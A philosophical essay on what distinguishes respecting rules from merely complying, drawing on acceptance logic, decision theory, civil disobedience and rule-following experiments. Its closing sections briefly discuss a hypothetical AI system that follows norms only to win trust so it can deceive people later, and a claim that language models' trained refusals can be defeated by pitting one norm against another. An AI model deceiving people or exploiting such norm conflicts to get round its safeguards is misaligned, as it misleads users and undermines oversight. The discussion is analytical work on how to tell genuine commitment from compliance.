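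The cost δ may be a fine, the neighbours' anger or the family's own guilt. Guala (2015), in *The Normativity of Institutions*, lists eight things someone might mean by "you ought to slow down", ranging from a threatened fine to divine punishment, and sees no need to choose among them. He thinks a theory of institutions should explain what norms do and leave the nature of their authority open. In the library, the charge Cem expected and the weight a more dutiful borrower gave to her obligation would both count as δ, so the theory, by design, does not distinguish fear from respect.

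Guala supports this approach with the example of apartheid. Nelson Mandela recalled that the black lawyers at the firm where he worked were expected not to use the same teacups as the white employees. Black South Africans mostly conformed to such rules because they feared punishment, and it would be bizarre to say that they had agreed to them. Yet apartheid was certainly an institution. An institution can therefore exist even if many of its members reject its rules entirely.

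Somebody still has to impose the punishments. In the model of authorities that supervise one another, a chain of agents who each obey for fear of the next had to end with an agent who had some other reason. A circle of officials may not need such an agent. If every official would punish any colleague who failed to enforce the rules, including the rule about punishing colleagues, then each may enforce them out of fear of the rest. This could be an equilibrium in which nobody accepts the rules, but it would be fragile, because officials who came to expect their colleagues to stop enforcing the rules would have no reason to continue. Members who accept the rules can keep an institution stable through such doubts, an advantage that even a self-interested ruler could appreciate.

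### What the owner may do

Searle thinks the theory leaves out the most important feature of institutions, which is that they create what he calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. These powers exist because people collectively recognise them. A banknote, for example, can be used to buy things only because people recognise it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape.

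Guala and Hindriks regard the constitutive rules that confer such powers as regulative rules with a name added. Suppose one rule makes all land north of the riverbed Nuer property, and another reserves Nuer property for Nuer cattle. Together they have the same effect as a single rule that reserves the northern land for Nuer cattle. The word "property" saves effort when there are many such rules, as "loan" did in the library, but it adds nothing to what the herders were already doing.

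Searle objects that the strategies in the grazing game do not describe property. "Graze if the land lies north" directs the Nuer to graze, but an owner may leave her land unused. Guala and Hindriks anticipate this difficulty and restate the rule as a permission for the Nuer and a prohibition on the Dinka. That gets the content of ownership right, but Searle asks where the prohibition comes from, since the payoffs only make it unwise for the Dinka to graze in the north.

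Changing the payoffs for one night shows the gap between compliance and respect. Suppose all the Nuer are away at a wedding, and a Dinka herder could graze her cattle in the north without a fight or any chance of discovery. Grazing is then worth 2 to her and staying away is worth 1. If the land is Nuer property, she would be trespassing, but nothing in the original game gives her a reason to stay away. One could add a δ for guilt, but people who feel guilty about trespassing generally think they ought not to trespass, so adding this δ would amount to assuming that she accepts the rule.

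Searle also compares driving with promising. Apart from the law, his only reason for driving on the right in America is that everybody else does. But he would still be bound by his own promises if other people began to break theirs. He believes that such an obligation gives a person a reason that does not depend on what she wants, and that recognising this reason can lead her to want to act on it. In a related criticism, Corrado Roversi argues that reducing constitutive rules to regulative rules plus some terminology cannot explain how people who take the internal point of view react to an institution's rationale.

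These are good arguments about what an obligation is, but weaker arguments that an institution needs its members' respect. Searle concedes that promising would disappear if everybody broke all their promises all the time, so some compliance is necessary on his view too. As Guala reports, Searle at first held that institutions depend on collective acceptance, but later asked only for collective "recognition", because people can recognise an institution and act within it while thinking it a bad thing. Mandela's colleagues could recognise the rule about teacups in this sense. Searle's considered position therefore implies that the members must understand the rules as conferring rights and duties, but not that each of them must take those duties as binding on herself.

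### Accepting something as a member

Other theorists start from the members' attitudes and do not need payoffs. Lorini, Longin, Gaudou and Herzig propose a formal language for this in *The logic of acceptance*. On their approach, an institution's constitutive rules, obligations and permissions hold because its members accept them, and the members can create and change these rules without an outside designer.

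The logic's central operator can be written Acc(G:x) φ. It means that the agents in the set G accept the sentence φ while functioning together as members of the institution x. For example, G might be the staff of the library, and φ the sentence that late borrowers owe 1 a day. In each situation, a model of the logic assigns to the staff a set of possible worlds that fit what they accept in that role. The formula is true if φ holds in all of these worlds.

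If the agents are not functioning as members of x, the set is empty and the formula is true of every sentence, even a contradiction. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (2009) therefore reads the operator as a conditional: if the agents identify themselves with the institution, they together accept φ. To express that the staff really do accept φ as members, one adds that they do not accept a contradiction:

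Acc(G:x) φ ∧ ¬Acc(G:x) ⊥,

where ⊥ stands for any contradiction.

Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, give the principles that govern the acceptance operator. If a group functioning as members of an institution accepts something, so does every subgroup. The group also accepts that whatever all its members individually accept in that role is true. No general principle makes the majority's view count as the group's, though a particular institution may adopt one. In one example, three judges agree to admit a student if and only if he is good at both mathematics and English, and to settle every question by majority. One judge thinks he is good at both, one only at mathematics, and one only at English. A majority therefore finds him good at mathematics and a majority finds him good at English, but a majority also votes against admitting him. According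 to the logic, the judges now accept a contradiction and cannot go on functioning as a committee on these terms. Each judge may have followed the rules faithfully, so an institution can fail even when every member respects its rules.

The language can also include an operator for belief, B(i) φ, which means that agent i believes φ. Herzig and Lorini connect the two operators by a principle of publicity, under which each member of a group that accepts φ believes that the group accepts φ. No principle requires the members to believe φ itself. In an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, the Communist Party of Ruritania accepts at the end of the 1980s that the capitalist countries will soon perish. The party line is public, so every member knows that the party accepts this, but none of them believes it.

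A lawyer is in a similar position when she accepts in court that her client is innocent but privately thinks him guilty. In the standard logic of belief, each person believes that if she believes something, it is true. If the same held for acceptance, the lawyer would believe that whatever she accepts in court is true. Since she knows she accepts that her client is innocent, she would have to believe that he is innocent. The logic does not extend the principle to acceptance, because belief aims at truth, whereas acceptance may serve another purpose, such as giving the client a proper defence.

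Now take Fay, who works at the library desk and thinks the late charge is foolish. She doubts that anybody really owes money for keeping a book, and at staff meetings she argues for abolishing the charge. With c for "late borrowers owe 1 a day" and x for the library, her attitudes are

Acc(Fay:x) c ∧ ¬Acc(Fay:x) ⊥ ∧ B(Fay) ¬c.

The three parts are consistent. When Dora brings her book back on day 16, Fay charges her 2. Fay would not let a friend off, and if the library raised the charge to 3 a day, she would collect that instead. She therefore meets all four conditions for respect: she recognises the rule, treats collecting the charge as something she has to do, does it, and would follow a different rule if the library made one. Her private opinion of the charge does not count against her.

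Her colleague Gil collects the charge only when the head librarian is within earshot. The corresponding formula is false of him when he is alone at the desk. If he is still functioning as a member of the library then, he doesn't accept c. If he isn't, he accepts c only in the trivial sense that the second part of the formula excludes. The acceptance needed for respect has to extend to all the situations in which the rule applies to him, so it should not lapse whenever he finds it convenient to stop thinking of himself as a librarian.

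An institution may survive even when nobody believes in its rules. In the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Lorini distinguishes aggregate attitudes, which only sum up the attitudes of individuals, from common attitudes, which everybody in the group is aware of. All the staff might think the charge foolish without any of them knowing that the others do. Their doubt would then be an aggregate attitude, but their acceptance of the charge would be a common one. They could go on charging people for years.

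It is less clear that all the members must accept the rules. The logic suits informal institutions in which no one has special powers and everyone has a say in the rules. Herzig and Lorini mention a possible extension in which the members accept whatever the leaders of the group all accept. But the members must still accept that their leaders' agreement settles the matter, and the black lawyers had not accepted this about teacups. The natural way to apply the logic to apartheid is to let G contain only the people who ran it. Hart similarly held that a legal system needs officials who accept its basic rules, while everybody else may obey for any reason. This seems right for most institutions that last, since a circle of frightened officials would be fragile.

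### A hundred record-keepers

Some people would follow a rule without either accepting it or fearing anyone. In an example from an online debate about whether factual beliefs depend on norms, a company employs 100 record-keepers, one after another, to track its money. Each inherits the books from the one before and could falsify them, which would make them wrong from then on. All of them make decisions by the same procedure, and none knows how many came before her. Each would quite like to falsify the books, but wants even more to know how much money the company has.

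Suppose falsifying the books is worth 1 to a keeper and inheriting accurate ones is worth 10. Because the keepers share a procedure and have the same information, they will all make the same choice. If they all falsify the books, only the first inherits accurate ones. A keeper who doesn't know her position has one chance in a hundred of being the first, so she can expect 1 + 10/100, or 1.1. If they all refrain, she gets 10, so she refrains.

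This reasoning assumes either that her choice is evidence of what earlier keepers chose, or that one procedure determines all the choices at once. Neither assumption requires her to be able to change the past. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates as well as what it causes, can support the first version of the reasoning. Updateless decision theory, on which an agent picks the best general policy for everyone in her position, supports the second. But a keeper who considers only the effects of her act will reject both versions, because the earlier keepers have already made their entries and, whatever these were, she gains 1 by falsifying the books now.

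The argument also depends on her not knowing her position. A keeper who knew she was the first could falsify the books without making the ones she inherited any less reliable. If the second keeper also knew her position and guessed what the first had done, she would have nothing left to protect. A critic found this ignorance contrived, and said the same of an earlier version in which learning programs always acted in step. People do not learn in step, and those who share a pasture or fishery often overuse it. The critic added that if few people reasoned this way in the past, someone who does so now has few earlier choices that correlate with her own.

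A further objection concerned mathematics, because the debate had begun with a professor tempted to publish false theorems. Other mathematicians can check proofs fairly easily, and a false theorem will eventually lead to a contradiction that somebody notices. A dishonest mathematician therefore has less reason than other researchers to fear that people like him have already corrupted his field. If that fear kept researchers honest, there should be more fraud in mathematics than in other fields, but the critic believed there was less. The defender of the argument had earlier made a more modest claim, that people do coordinate on honest mathematics and that learning a good decision theory should not make them worse at it. This is a reasonable requirement for a decision theory, but it does not show that the argument motivates honest people.

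Even if the argument works, that does not mean the keepers respect the company's rules. Suppose a rule requires keepers to make true entries, and they all know it. They recognise the rule and conform to it, but they conform because they want accurate information. If the company had instead required them to round every entry to the nearest thousand, the errors would have built up from one keeper to the next, so by the same reasoning as before, each would still have entered exact figures. Their decisions depend on what they want to know and not on what the company requires, so they fail the conditions of acceptance and dependence.

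The keepers also differ from readers who keep quiet in a library as long as the others do, because those readers have to form expectations about other people, while each keeper infers what the others did from her own decision. Under the right conditions, an institution's members could keep its books with perfect honesty without respecting its rules, facing sanctions or observing one another. Few real companies meet those conditions, and most companies employ auditors.

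### Breaking the law openly

A person can also respect rules without complying with them, and this need not involve a mistake like Dora's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act that is contrary to law and usually aims to change a law or policy. Rawls thought that people who disobey openly and accept the legal consequences express fidelity to law, although at its outer edge. He had in mind a nearly just society that still contains some serious injustices.

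Suppose a law reserves the front seats of buses for white passengers. A black passenger tells the police that she will sit at the front on Monday, does so, goes quietly when they arrest her, and later pays the fine. She recognises the seating law and knows she is breaking it. She does not count the obligation to sit at the back as her own, so she fails the conditions of acceptance and conformity on beliefs. She may still meet the condition of dependence once that condition excludes immoral alternatives. She would have sat elsewhere if the law had closed the front seats for repairs or reserved them for people with broken legs.

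Her attitude to the rest of the law is different. Her violation obliges her to submit to arrest and pay a fine, and she does both because she thinks the courts have authority over her. She would have accepted another reasonable penalty if they had imposed it. She therefore meets all four conditions for the rules about arrest and punishment, and presumably for most other laws. She does not respect every rule of the system, but she respects far more of it than a driver who obeys every law because he is afraid of prison.

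Paying the fine does not by itself show respect for the rules. A footballer who handles the ball on the line may also accept being sent off without complaint, but he breaks the rule to gain an advantage over people who are keeping it, whereas the passenger asks the public to reconsider the rule. The radical historian Howard Zinn argued that a person who is right to break an unjust law has no duty to accept punishment for it. A protester who agrees with Zinn and escapes may be just as conscientious as the passenger, but she does not respect the rules about punishment, at least as they apply to her case.

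Protesters sometimes break a law they do not object to, and Rawls allowed for this kind of indirect protest. If the seating law were hard to break in public, the passenger might sit down in the road instead. She would accept the traffic law she was breaking but regard her obligation to oppose segregation as more important. That would make her more like Ana, who left her library book at home to take a neighbour to hospital.

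A third protester might believe that the constitution makes the seating law void. As she understands the legal system, she has no obligation to sit at the back, and if the courts agree, she has broken no valid law. She is bringing a test case, which Rawls distinguished from civil disobedience by stipulating that the disobedient person is prepared to oppose the law even if the courts uphold it.

### Two sets of rules

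Ana's obligation to her neighbour did not come from a written code. People can also belong to two institutions that make incompatible demands on them. For example, a clerk who keeps a hospital library's records might belong to a librarians' association whose code forbids her to show anybody what a patient has borrowed. Her library receives public money, so a town bylaw requires it to give the auditor its complete records by Friday.

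When two rules of the library conflicted, the library could rank one above the other. Here, no one has authority over both the town and the association. The clerk could merge their rules into one system, but the cautious output would then contain neither the obligation to hand over the records nor the obligation to withhold them. This would not help her much, because the association would still judge her by its code and the auditor by the bylaw. Pigozzi and van der Torre list the merging of normative systems among their fifteen challenges for the logic of norms.

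Acceptance logic can describe her state of mind without contradiction because it attaches each acceptance to an institution. Herzig and Lorini imagine three people who accept, as French citizens, that the President is the supreme authority and, as Catholics, that the Pope is. They can even accept, as Catholics, that they accept the President's authority as citizens. Similarly, the clerk accepts, as a member of the association, that she must withhold the records and, as an employee under the bylaw, that she must hand them over. But she has to do one or the other on Friday, and the logic does not settle which.

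Suppose she decides that the patients' privacy matters more. She withholds the records, writes to the auditor before the deadline to explain why, and sends him the total number of loans. She meets all four conditions for respecting the association's code. If the code had allowed her to show the records to auditors, she would have done so.

She also recognises the bylaw and counts its demand as her own, which is why she writes the letter. But she knowingly fails to conform to it. Her decisions depend on the bylaw only within limits. She would have sent the totals by Wednesday if the town had asked for them by then, but she would have refused again if it had asked for the full records by post.

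| | Recognition | Acceptance | Conformity on beliefs | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger: seating law | yes | no | no | only on tolerable alternatives |
| Passenger: arrest and fines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clerk: association's code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clerk: town bylaw | yes | yes | no | only where the code leaves room |

On the strict definition, the clerk fails to respect the bylaw on Friday. The weaker version of the third condition excuses her violation, because she cannot fulfil the bylaw together with a more important obligation that she accepts. If dependence allows the same exception, she can respect both systems even though nobody in her position could comply with both. This seems the better result, because otherwise people would become unable to respect an institution just by joining another whose rules conflicted with its own.

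The excuse works only if privacy is more important than the audit. Neither institution is well placed to judge that, because the association will probably rank its code first and the town its bylaw. The clerk has to use her own judgement, and a colleague who respected both systems just as much might hand over the records and write an apology to the association.

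## Can an observer tell respect from compliance?

The clerk and her colleague act differently although they respect the same rules. Two people with different attitudes to a rule may also act the same way. The conditions for respect concern what agents believe, what they count as binding, and what they would do if the rules changed. A librarian who has only a box of old loan slips knows what each borrower did, but not whether the borrower met these conditions.

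### Two identical records

Suppose Ana and Cem have each borrowed forty books and returned every one by day 14. Their slips look the same, even though Ana returned her books because of the rule and Cem returned his because the charge he expected was always high enough.

One can construct such a pair for almost any respectful agent. For each situation in which someone has observed the agent, let g be what it could gain by a violation, s the sanction, and q the probability of the sanction. Imagine a second agent that has the same tastes but accepts none of the rules. It commits the violation if g is greater than qs, and otherwise does whatever it likes best among the actions that fit its obligations. If the respectful agent also does what it likes best among those actions, and qs is greater than g in every observed situation, the two agents make identical decisions in all of them.

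The better a library enforces its rules, the more often the expected charge, qs, exceeds the gain from keeping a book, g, so borrowing records show less about borrowers at a strict library than at a lax one. If the observer knew the figures, a single punctual return when q was 0 would rule out the second agent. But Cem decides by his own estimate of q, which may be wrong. He might return a book while the librarian is on holiday because he hadn't heard that she was away. An observer who can only guess at his estimates can attribute every punctual return to the charge, unless the gain from keeping the book was larger than the whole charge, since giving up a gain of 50 to avoid a charge of 5 would leave him worse off even if he were certain to be charged.

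### Changes that separate the borrowers

To learn more, the observer has to change something. Ben still returns his books out of habit. Add Hugo, who cares about neither the rule nor the money but wants the librarian to think well of him, and consider three changes:

- The till breaks, and everybody knows that the library will collect no charges this month.
- The library moves its deadline to day 10 and announces this, but its billing computer still counts from day 14.
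- A burst pipe destroys the library's records of who has which book, and borrowers have to return books at night through a slot in the door.

| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fortnight | returns on day 12 | returns on day 12 | returns on day 12 | returns on day 12 |
| No charges | returns | returns | keeps the book | returns |
| Deadline on day 10, charges from day 14 | returns by day 10 | returns on day 12 | returns on day 12 | returns by day 10 |
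| Records destroyed | returns | returns | keeps the book | keeps the book |

No single change separates Ana from all the others. Removing the charge exposes only Cem. The new deadline exposes Ben and Cem, though it would expose only Ben if somebody had updated the computer. The burst pipe creates a case that no sanction covers, not even the librarian's disapproval, so it exposes Hugo and Cem but not Ben.

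The borrowers must also believe the change is real. If Cem suspects the librarian has invented the burst pipe to catch thieves, he will return the book. Nobody can put Ana through the same fortnight twice, once with a charge and once without. Experimenters compare groups of people instead, but they learn more about the groups than about any one member.

### Dispositions and reasons

Perhaps respect is nothing more than a pattern of such dispositions. Gilbert Ryle defended this kind of view about many mental words in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). To call a man vain, for example, is to say how he tends to behave, not to report something hidden that causes his behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's related view, as Fleig-Goldstein explains it, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it helps us predict and explain what it does. On such a view, an observer who knew what Ana would do in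 every situation would have nothing left to learn about her respect for the rules.

A possible counterexample is a borrower who believes that the patron saint of libraries punishes every broken library rule in the next life. She would behave just like Ana in every row of the table, because she believes the saint enforces the new deadline when the library changes it and keeps records that burst pipes can't damage. Yet she seems to be in the same position as Cem, except that the punishment she fears is more certain.

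A defender of the dispositional view can reply that the two have different dispositions after all, since the religious borrower would keep the book if she lost her faith and Ana would not. They do, but we found the difference by asking why the religious borrower returns her books and imagining that reason gone. Without some idea of her reasons, we would not have known which of countless possible changes to consider. Alan Millar holds that a commitment is itself a reason to act in certain ways. Christine Korsgaard describes self-government as a capacity to ask whether the possible grounds of one's actions are good reasons, and to act on the answer. Both accounts explain why losing her faith is a relevant test, unlike repainting the library.

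The reply about reasons seems right as an account of what respect is. However, it doesn't give the observer a new source of evidence. People can state their reasons, but Cem and Hugo both have a motive to say what Ana would say.

### Waiting at a red light

Economists have tried to remove the ordinary motives for conforming to see who still conforms. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, had subjects at Maastricht University guide a stick figure past five red lights on a screen. Each subject started with €8 and lost €0.08 for every second the task took. Each light turned green five seconds after the figure reached it, but the subject could press a button and walk on at once. Waiting at all five lights therefore cost €2. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, and mentioned no penalty. If a subject asked about the consequences of walking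 on red, the experimenter replied that the instructions contained all the relevant information. About 62.5% followed the rule.

Of the 600 subjects, 48 received instructions that explained when the lights would change but did not state a rule. In a referee's report on a later study (*Peer Review File*, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Kimbrough says that some of these subjects still waited, though waiting was less common than with the rule. Stating the rule therefore made a difference, as the dependence condition requires, but people also already have a rule about red lights from everyday traffic. To avoid this, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, replaced the lights with an abstract choice between two actions, putting each ball in a blue bucket or a yellow one. The rule was to use the blue bucket, but the yellow one paid more. Among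 1,138 people in five countries, the average rate of rule-following was 56%.

Waiting at the lights also predicted behaviour in a game with quite different rules, which some subjects played after the first task. They played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round they could keep 50 tokens or put some into a common account, which paid every member half a token for each token in it. Without telling the subjects, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped those who had waited longest together. These groups kept up their contributions, while contributions soon fell in the groups that had waited less. In randomly mixed groups, waiting did not predict contributions. Their explanation is that people who care about rules follow a norm of contributing as long as others do, so their contributions last only when the rest of the group also keeps contributing.

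The largest study of this kind is Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo's *Why people follow rules* (2025), which attributes conformity to four things: intrinsic respect for rules, external incentives such as fines, social expectations (what people think others do and approve of), and social preferences (concern for how one's actions affect others). The 14,034 participants, most of them online workers in the United States, moved a circle past a light that turned green after 12 seconds. They started with 20 units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit per second. Passing the light before it turned green broke the rule but carried no penalty and hurt nobody, which left only respect and social expectations as reasons to wait.

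Of the 4,970 participants who went straight to the task, 70.0% waited, compared with 57.8% of another 2,762 who first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn. Some of the first group may therefore have waited because they had not thought about what it would cost them. In an abstract version, which replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, 59.7% waited.

To separate respect from expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked 159 other participants to decide in advance whether to wait in five cases, which ranged from hardly anybody else following the rule to nearly everybody following it. Of these, 20% chose to wait in all five cases, 34% in none, and 31% only once enough other people followed the rule. The rest showed no consistent pattern. A separate group of 158 decided in cases that varied by how many people disapproved of violations, and 19% of them always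 chose to wait. After combining these results with a later repetition, the researchers estimated the share of unconditional rule-followers at about 23%, which they treat as a lower bound on intrinsic respect.

Under the definition of respect used so far, the figure could be too low because it leaves out people who accept a rule but follow it only while others do their part, some of whom may respect it within that limit. It could also be too high because it includes anyone who gave the same answer five times without much thought.

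Participants were also less likely to wait when they saw others break the rule. When they saw six others go through the red light, 55% still waited, compared with 77% of those who played that round alone. One violator among several peers lowered the share who waited by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone else obey made little difference. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* that examples of violation lead to further violations.

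### Adding a sanction

In their last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added the missing motives back one at a time. Separate groups said what they would do in the five cases.

| Version | Consequence of going through on red | Waited | Chose to wait in all five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 55% | 27% |
| Charity | the Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| Weak sanction | the same, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
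| Strong sanction | the same, and a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

According to the replies to referees that Nature Human Behaviour published, someone who waits keeps 7 units and someone who goes through keeps 17. If q is the chance of losing everything, going through is worth 17(1 − q) on average, which is more than 7 when q is below about 0.59. Cem would therefore go through under the weak sanction and wait under the strong one. The share who waited would have risen from 0 to 100% if all the participants were like Cem, and would have been 100% in both versions if they were all like Ana. It actually rose from 62% to 78%, which suggests that the strong sanction changed the decisions of roughly one person in six.

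More than a fifth still went through when doing so was a bad bet. Some may have been gambling, and others may have expected most people to break the rule and followed their example. In the versions with a sanction, the last column doesn't measure respect. A person like Cem would choose to wait in all five cases under the strong sanction, because what other people do or think doesn't affect his chance of losing the money.

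The study assumes that people weigh all four kinds of motive against one another. Raz would say that someone who accepts a rule excludes some of these considerations from the weighing, and Hoeft et al. (2025) draw the same contrast between his account of legal norms and the economists'. The experiments cannot distinguish the two accounts because waiting cost about the same in every version. If the cost rose from 10 units to 1,000, people who weigh the rule against their earnings should start to break it at some point, while people who exclude such earnings from consideration should not.

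### Pleasing the experimenter

People like Hugo are a problem for all these experiments, because a subject who waits at a pointless red light may only be doing what the experimenter seems to want. The referees of the 2025 study raised several versions of this worry. Online workers may fear that a bad rating would lose them future jobs, and others may wish to help science or to show that they can follow instructions.

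Fear of a bad rating would make the online participants more like Cem than like Ana. Gächter and colleagues think this fear explains little of the rule-following, because 60.2% of 103 students also followed the rule in a laboratory at Nottingham, where such ratings don't exist. But the experimenter there knew who the students were, so the students also had reasons to make a good impression.

The reply to the objection about a general wish to please is that rules are demands, so a readiness to do what an experimenter demands is what is being studied. Kimbrough had similarly asked why people who did not care about norms would care about an experimenter's demands at all. He also reports that waiting was not associated with respect for authority as measured by a questionnaire on moral values.

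These replies would satisfy someone who wants to predict behaviour, but they don't establish respect for the rule. Subjects who wait to please the experimenter are respecting a person, like the child who returns his library books because his mother wants him to. An experimenter could separate the two by stating the rule and then having an assistant let slip that the study would be more interesting if people broke the rule. Subjects who respect the rule would still wait, while those who only want to please the experimenter would go through.

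The experiments therefore show that many people will pay to follow a rule even when they face no sanction and breaking it would harm nobody else. They are weaker evidence about people's reasons. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman says that people act partly "out of a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". That may well be true of tax law, but the experiments did not measure beliefs about legitimacy, and the rule about the circle had no purpose that could make it legitimate.

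### Learning the rules by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed artificial agents that infer from other agents' behaviour which norms they follow, but not why they follow them. The agents live in a simulated world with apple trees, marked territories and a river, where apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. One possible norm forbids picking apples in somebody else's territory. Another obliges agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

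A newcomer begins by giving every norm a low probability. It assumes that the others pursue their own interests while complying with a shared set of norms N, and that they know for certain what N contains. It can then calculate how likely any action would be if N were in force. When it sees an agent do a, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(N | history and a) ∝ P(a | history, N) × P(N | history).

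For example, suppose the newcomer assigns a probability of 0.1 to the norm against picking other agents' apples, and then sees a hungry agent walk past a neighbour's tree. Suppose a hungry agent would do this 95% of the time if the norm were in force and 20% if it were not. The probability of the norm rises to about 0.35, and after two more such observations to about 0.92. One theft would then bring it down to about 0.43. Checking every possible combination of norms this way would take too long, so the agents use an approximation.

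Once a norm's probability passes a threshold, the agent complies with it. (In another version, the agent picks a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows it for a while, then picks again.) The agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than programs that learn norms by trial and error from sanctions. The norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents, and groups that started with different beliefs about the norms came to share one set.

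An observer can use this method to learn what the rules are, but not who respects them. The evidence is behaviour that seems to go against self-interest, and a hidden sanction can produce the same behaviour. The hungry agent may have walked past the tree because the neighbour keeps a fierce dog. If so, the newcomer will accurately predict that nobody picks those apples, but be wrong about why. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their assumption about what the other agents know may be inaccurate too, since those agents might also be unsure about the norms. They make it because inferring the norms directly is much easier than inferring what everyone believes about them.

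The model's design fixes the agents' attitude to the norms. Each agent has a fixed cost for violating a norm it believes in, which represents its intrinsic motivation to comply, and once it is sure enough of a norm, it plans to follow it. No agent knows a norm and rejects it, as a burglar does. The agents do meet something like the dependence condition, because in a population with different norms they would have learned and followed those. It is unclear whether the cost amounts to acceptance, just as it was for the herders' δ, which could stand for guilt or for a fine.

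### Testing a commitment

Fleig-Goldstein wants a test that an observer can apply without first knowing what a system believes or wants. He also says which of his four classes of agent deserve praise or blame.

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to it | moral agent, praiseworthy | accountable, and blameworthy at first sight |
| Not committed to it | mere conformance, not praiseworthy | incompetent system, not accountable |

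Ana belongs in the top left cell and Dora in the top right, although Dora's mistake about the date may excuse her. Cem is in the bottom left as long as the library charges people, but moves to the bottom right when the till breaks. That move seems wrong, because he understands the deadline and it is natural to blame him for ignoring it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts something close to this result. He treats agents that persistently fail to adjust as lacking a capacity, and thinks we may still exclude or confine them, though not because they deserve to suffer.

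His test looks for meta-reflection, the capacity to adapt when one's limitations change. The observer adds or removes a limitation, such as hunger or a poor memory, and keeps the rewards the same. If the agent switches to the best available strategy, it is committed to the goal, at least within those bounds. Only changes that make the goal harder or easier to achieve count. For example, staying vegan after moving from one vegan-friendly city to another is little evidence of commitment.

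The test gives a partial ranking of commitments. One agent is more strongly committed than another if the limitations that make it fail are only some of those that make the other fail. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would eat it when starving or to be polite. But the test may not rank a vegan who would eat meat only to be polite against one who would eat it only when a restaurant serves nothing else.

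The test can also distinguish weakness from an exception in the norm. Suppose two vegans would both eat meat on a desert island, but only one thinks this would be wrong. With more willpower, the one who thinks it wrong might hold out, while the other would still eat, because her norm permits it. The test could also help with the reader who chats in the library once everyone else does. If better self-control would keep her quiet, she probably thinks the rule of silence still applies.

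Visible remorse is a less reliable test. In experiments, dogs looked guilty even when they had done nothing wrong, if they expected a scolding. The look is therefore not good evidence that a dog knows it has broken a rule, though many owners think it is. Dora's readiness to pay the charge is better evidence than a guilty look, though Hugo would also have paid at once.

Deception is the hardest case for the test. A system that recycles only to make people trust it, so that it can mislead them later, will keep recycling when the bins are further away and find another way when the lorry breaks down, so it passes. Fleig-Goldstein replies that the system really is committed to recycling, as a subgoal of its commitment to deceive, and that the same difficulty arises with people. He is willing to say something similar about a smart toaster that fetches its own bread. He also argues that passing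 the test entails a limited commitment, rather than just being evidence of one, so only predictions about untested conditions can be wrong.

But the entailment depends on his claim that adapting to changed limitations is sufficient for commitment, which the recycler makes doubtful. Even if we accept his use of "commitment", it isn't enough for respect, since Cem would also pass the test if the charge was high enough. To tell Cem from Ana, the observer also has to vary what Cem stands to gain. Fleig-Goldstein comes close to this in discussing Plato's story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He suggests that many people's moral principles would lapse if they owned one. But a careful deceiver may never believe that the ring works.

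Looking inside the system may not let an observer tell respect from compliance either. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will soon be able to read an artificial system's beliefs and desires from its internal states. He cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, programs that try to detect from a language model's internal states whether it takes a sentence to be true. The probes they examined failed to generalise even to the negations of sentences. He may be too pessimistic, but even a perfect reading of what a system believes about a rule would show only that it recognises the rule, as Cem does.

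### Rules in a separate module

An observer can sometimes read a program's rules directly, because the designers have put them in a separate part. Neufeld's Pac-Man player has such a part, called a normative supervisor, which uses a written set of rules to identify moves that would be violations. Designers can place a supervisor between the player and the game, where it blocks forbidden moves, or use it during training to penalize the player whenever it breaks a rule.

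Suppose the rule forbids eating blue ghosts, and both kinds of player have kept to it for a thousand games. The designers then edit the file to forbid eating orange ghosts instead. The player with the blocking supervisor follows the new rule from its next move. The player that learned from penalties, and now plays without a supervisor, keeps avoiding blue ghosts until somebody retrains it. During training it was like Cem, because penalties shaped what it did. Afterwards it is more like Ben, who would keep his habit even if the deadline were abolished.

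If the designers remove the blocking supervisor, the player will eat any ghost that is worth points. So the player and the supervisor together meet the condition of dependence, but the player alone does not even recognise the rule. Whether the combination respects the rule depends partly on whether we count the supervisor as part of the agent. If Ana's brother returned all her books on time, we would not credit her with respect for the deadline. But if she consulted a list of the library's rules whenever she borrowed a book, we would not credit her with less respect for the rules because she used a list.

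Other designers try to put the rules into the system's own reasoning. In Constitutional AI, a language model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which Fleig-Goldstein compares to an internal conscience. He also reports Raphaël Millière's criticism that the usual training methods produce only surface habits, such as refusing certain requests. According to Millière, people can defeat these habits by setting one norm, such as honesty, against another, such as avoiding harm, because the system cannot reason through the conflict. An observer can also use such conflicts as a test. The hospital clerk wrote to the auditor to explain herself, which someone who had merely learned to refuse requests for records would probably not have done.
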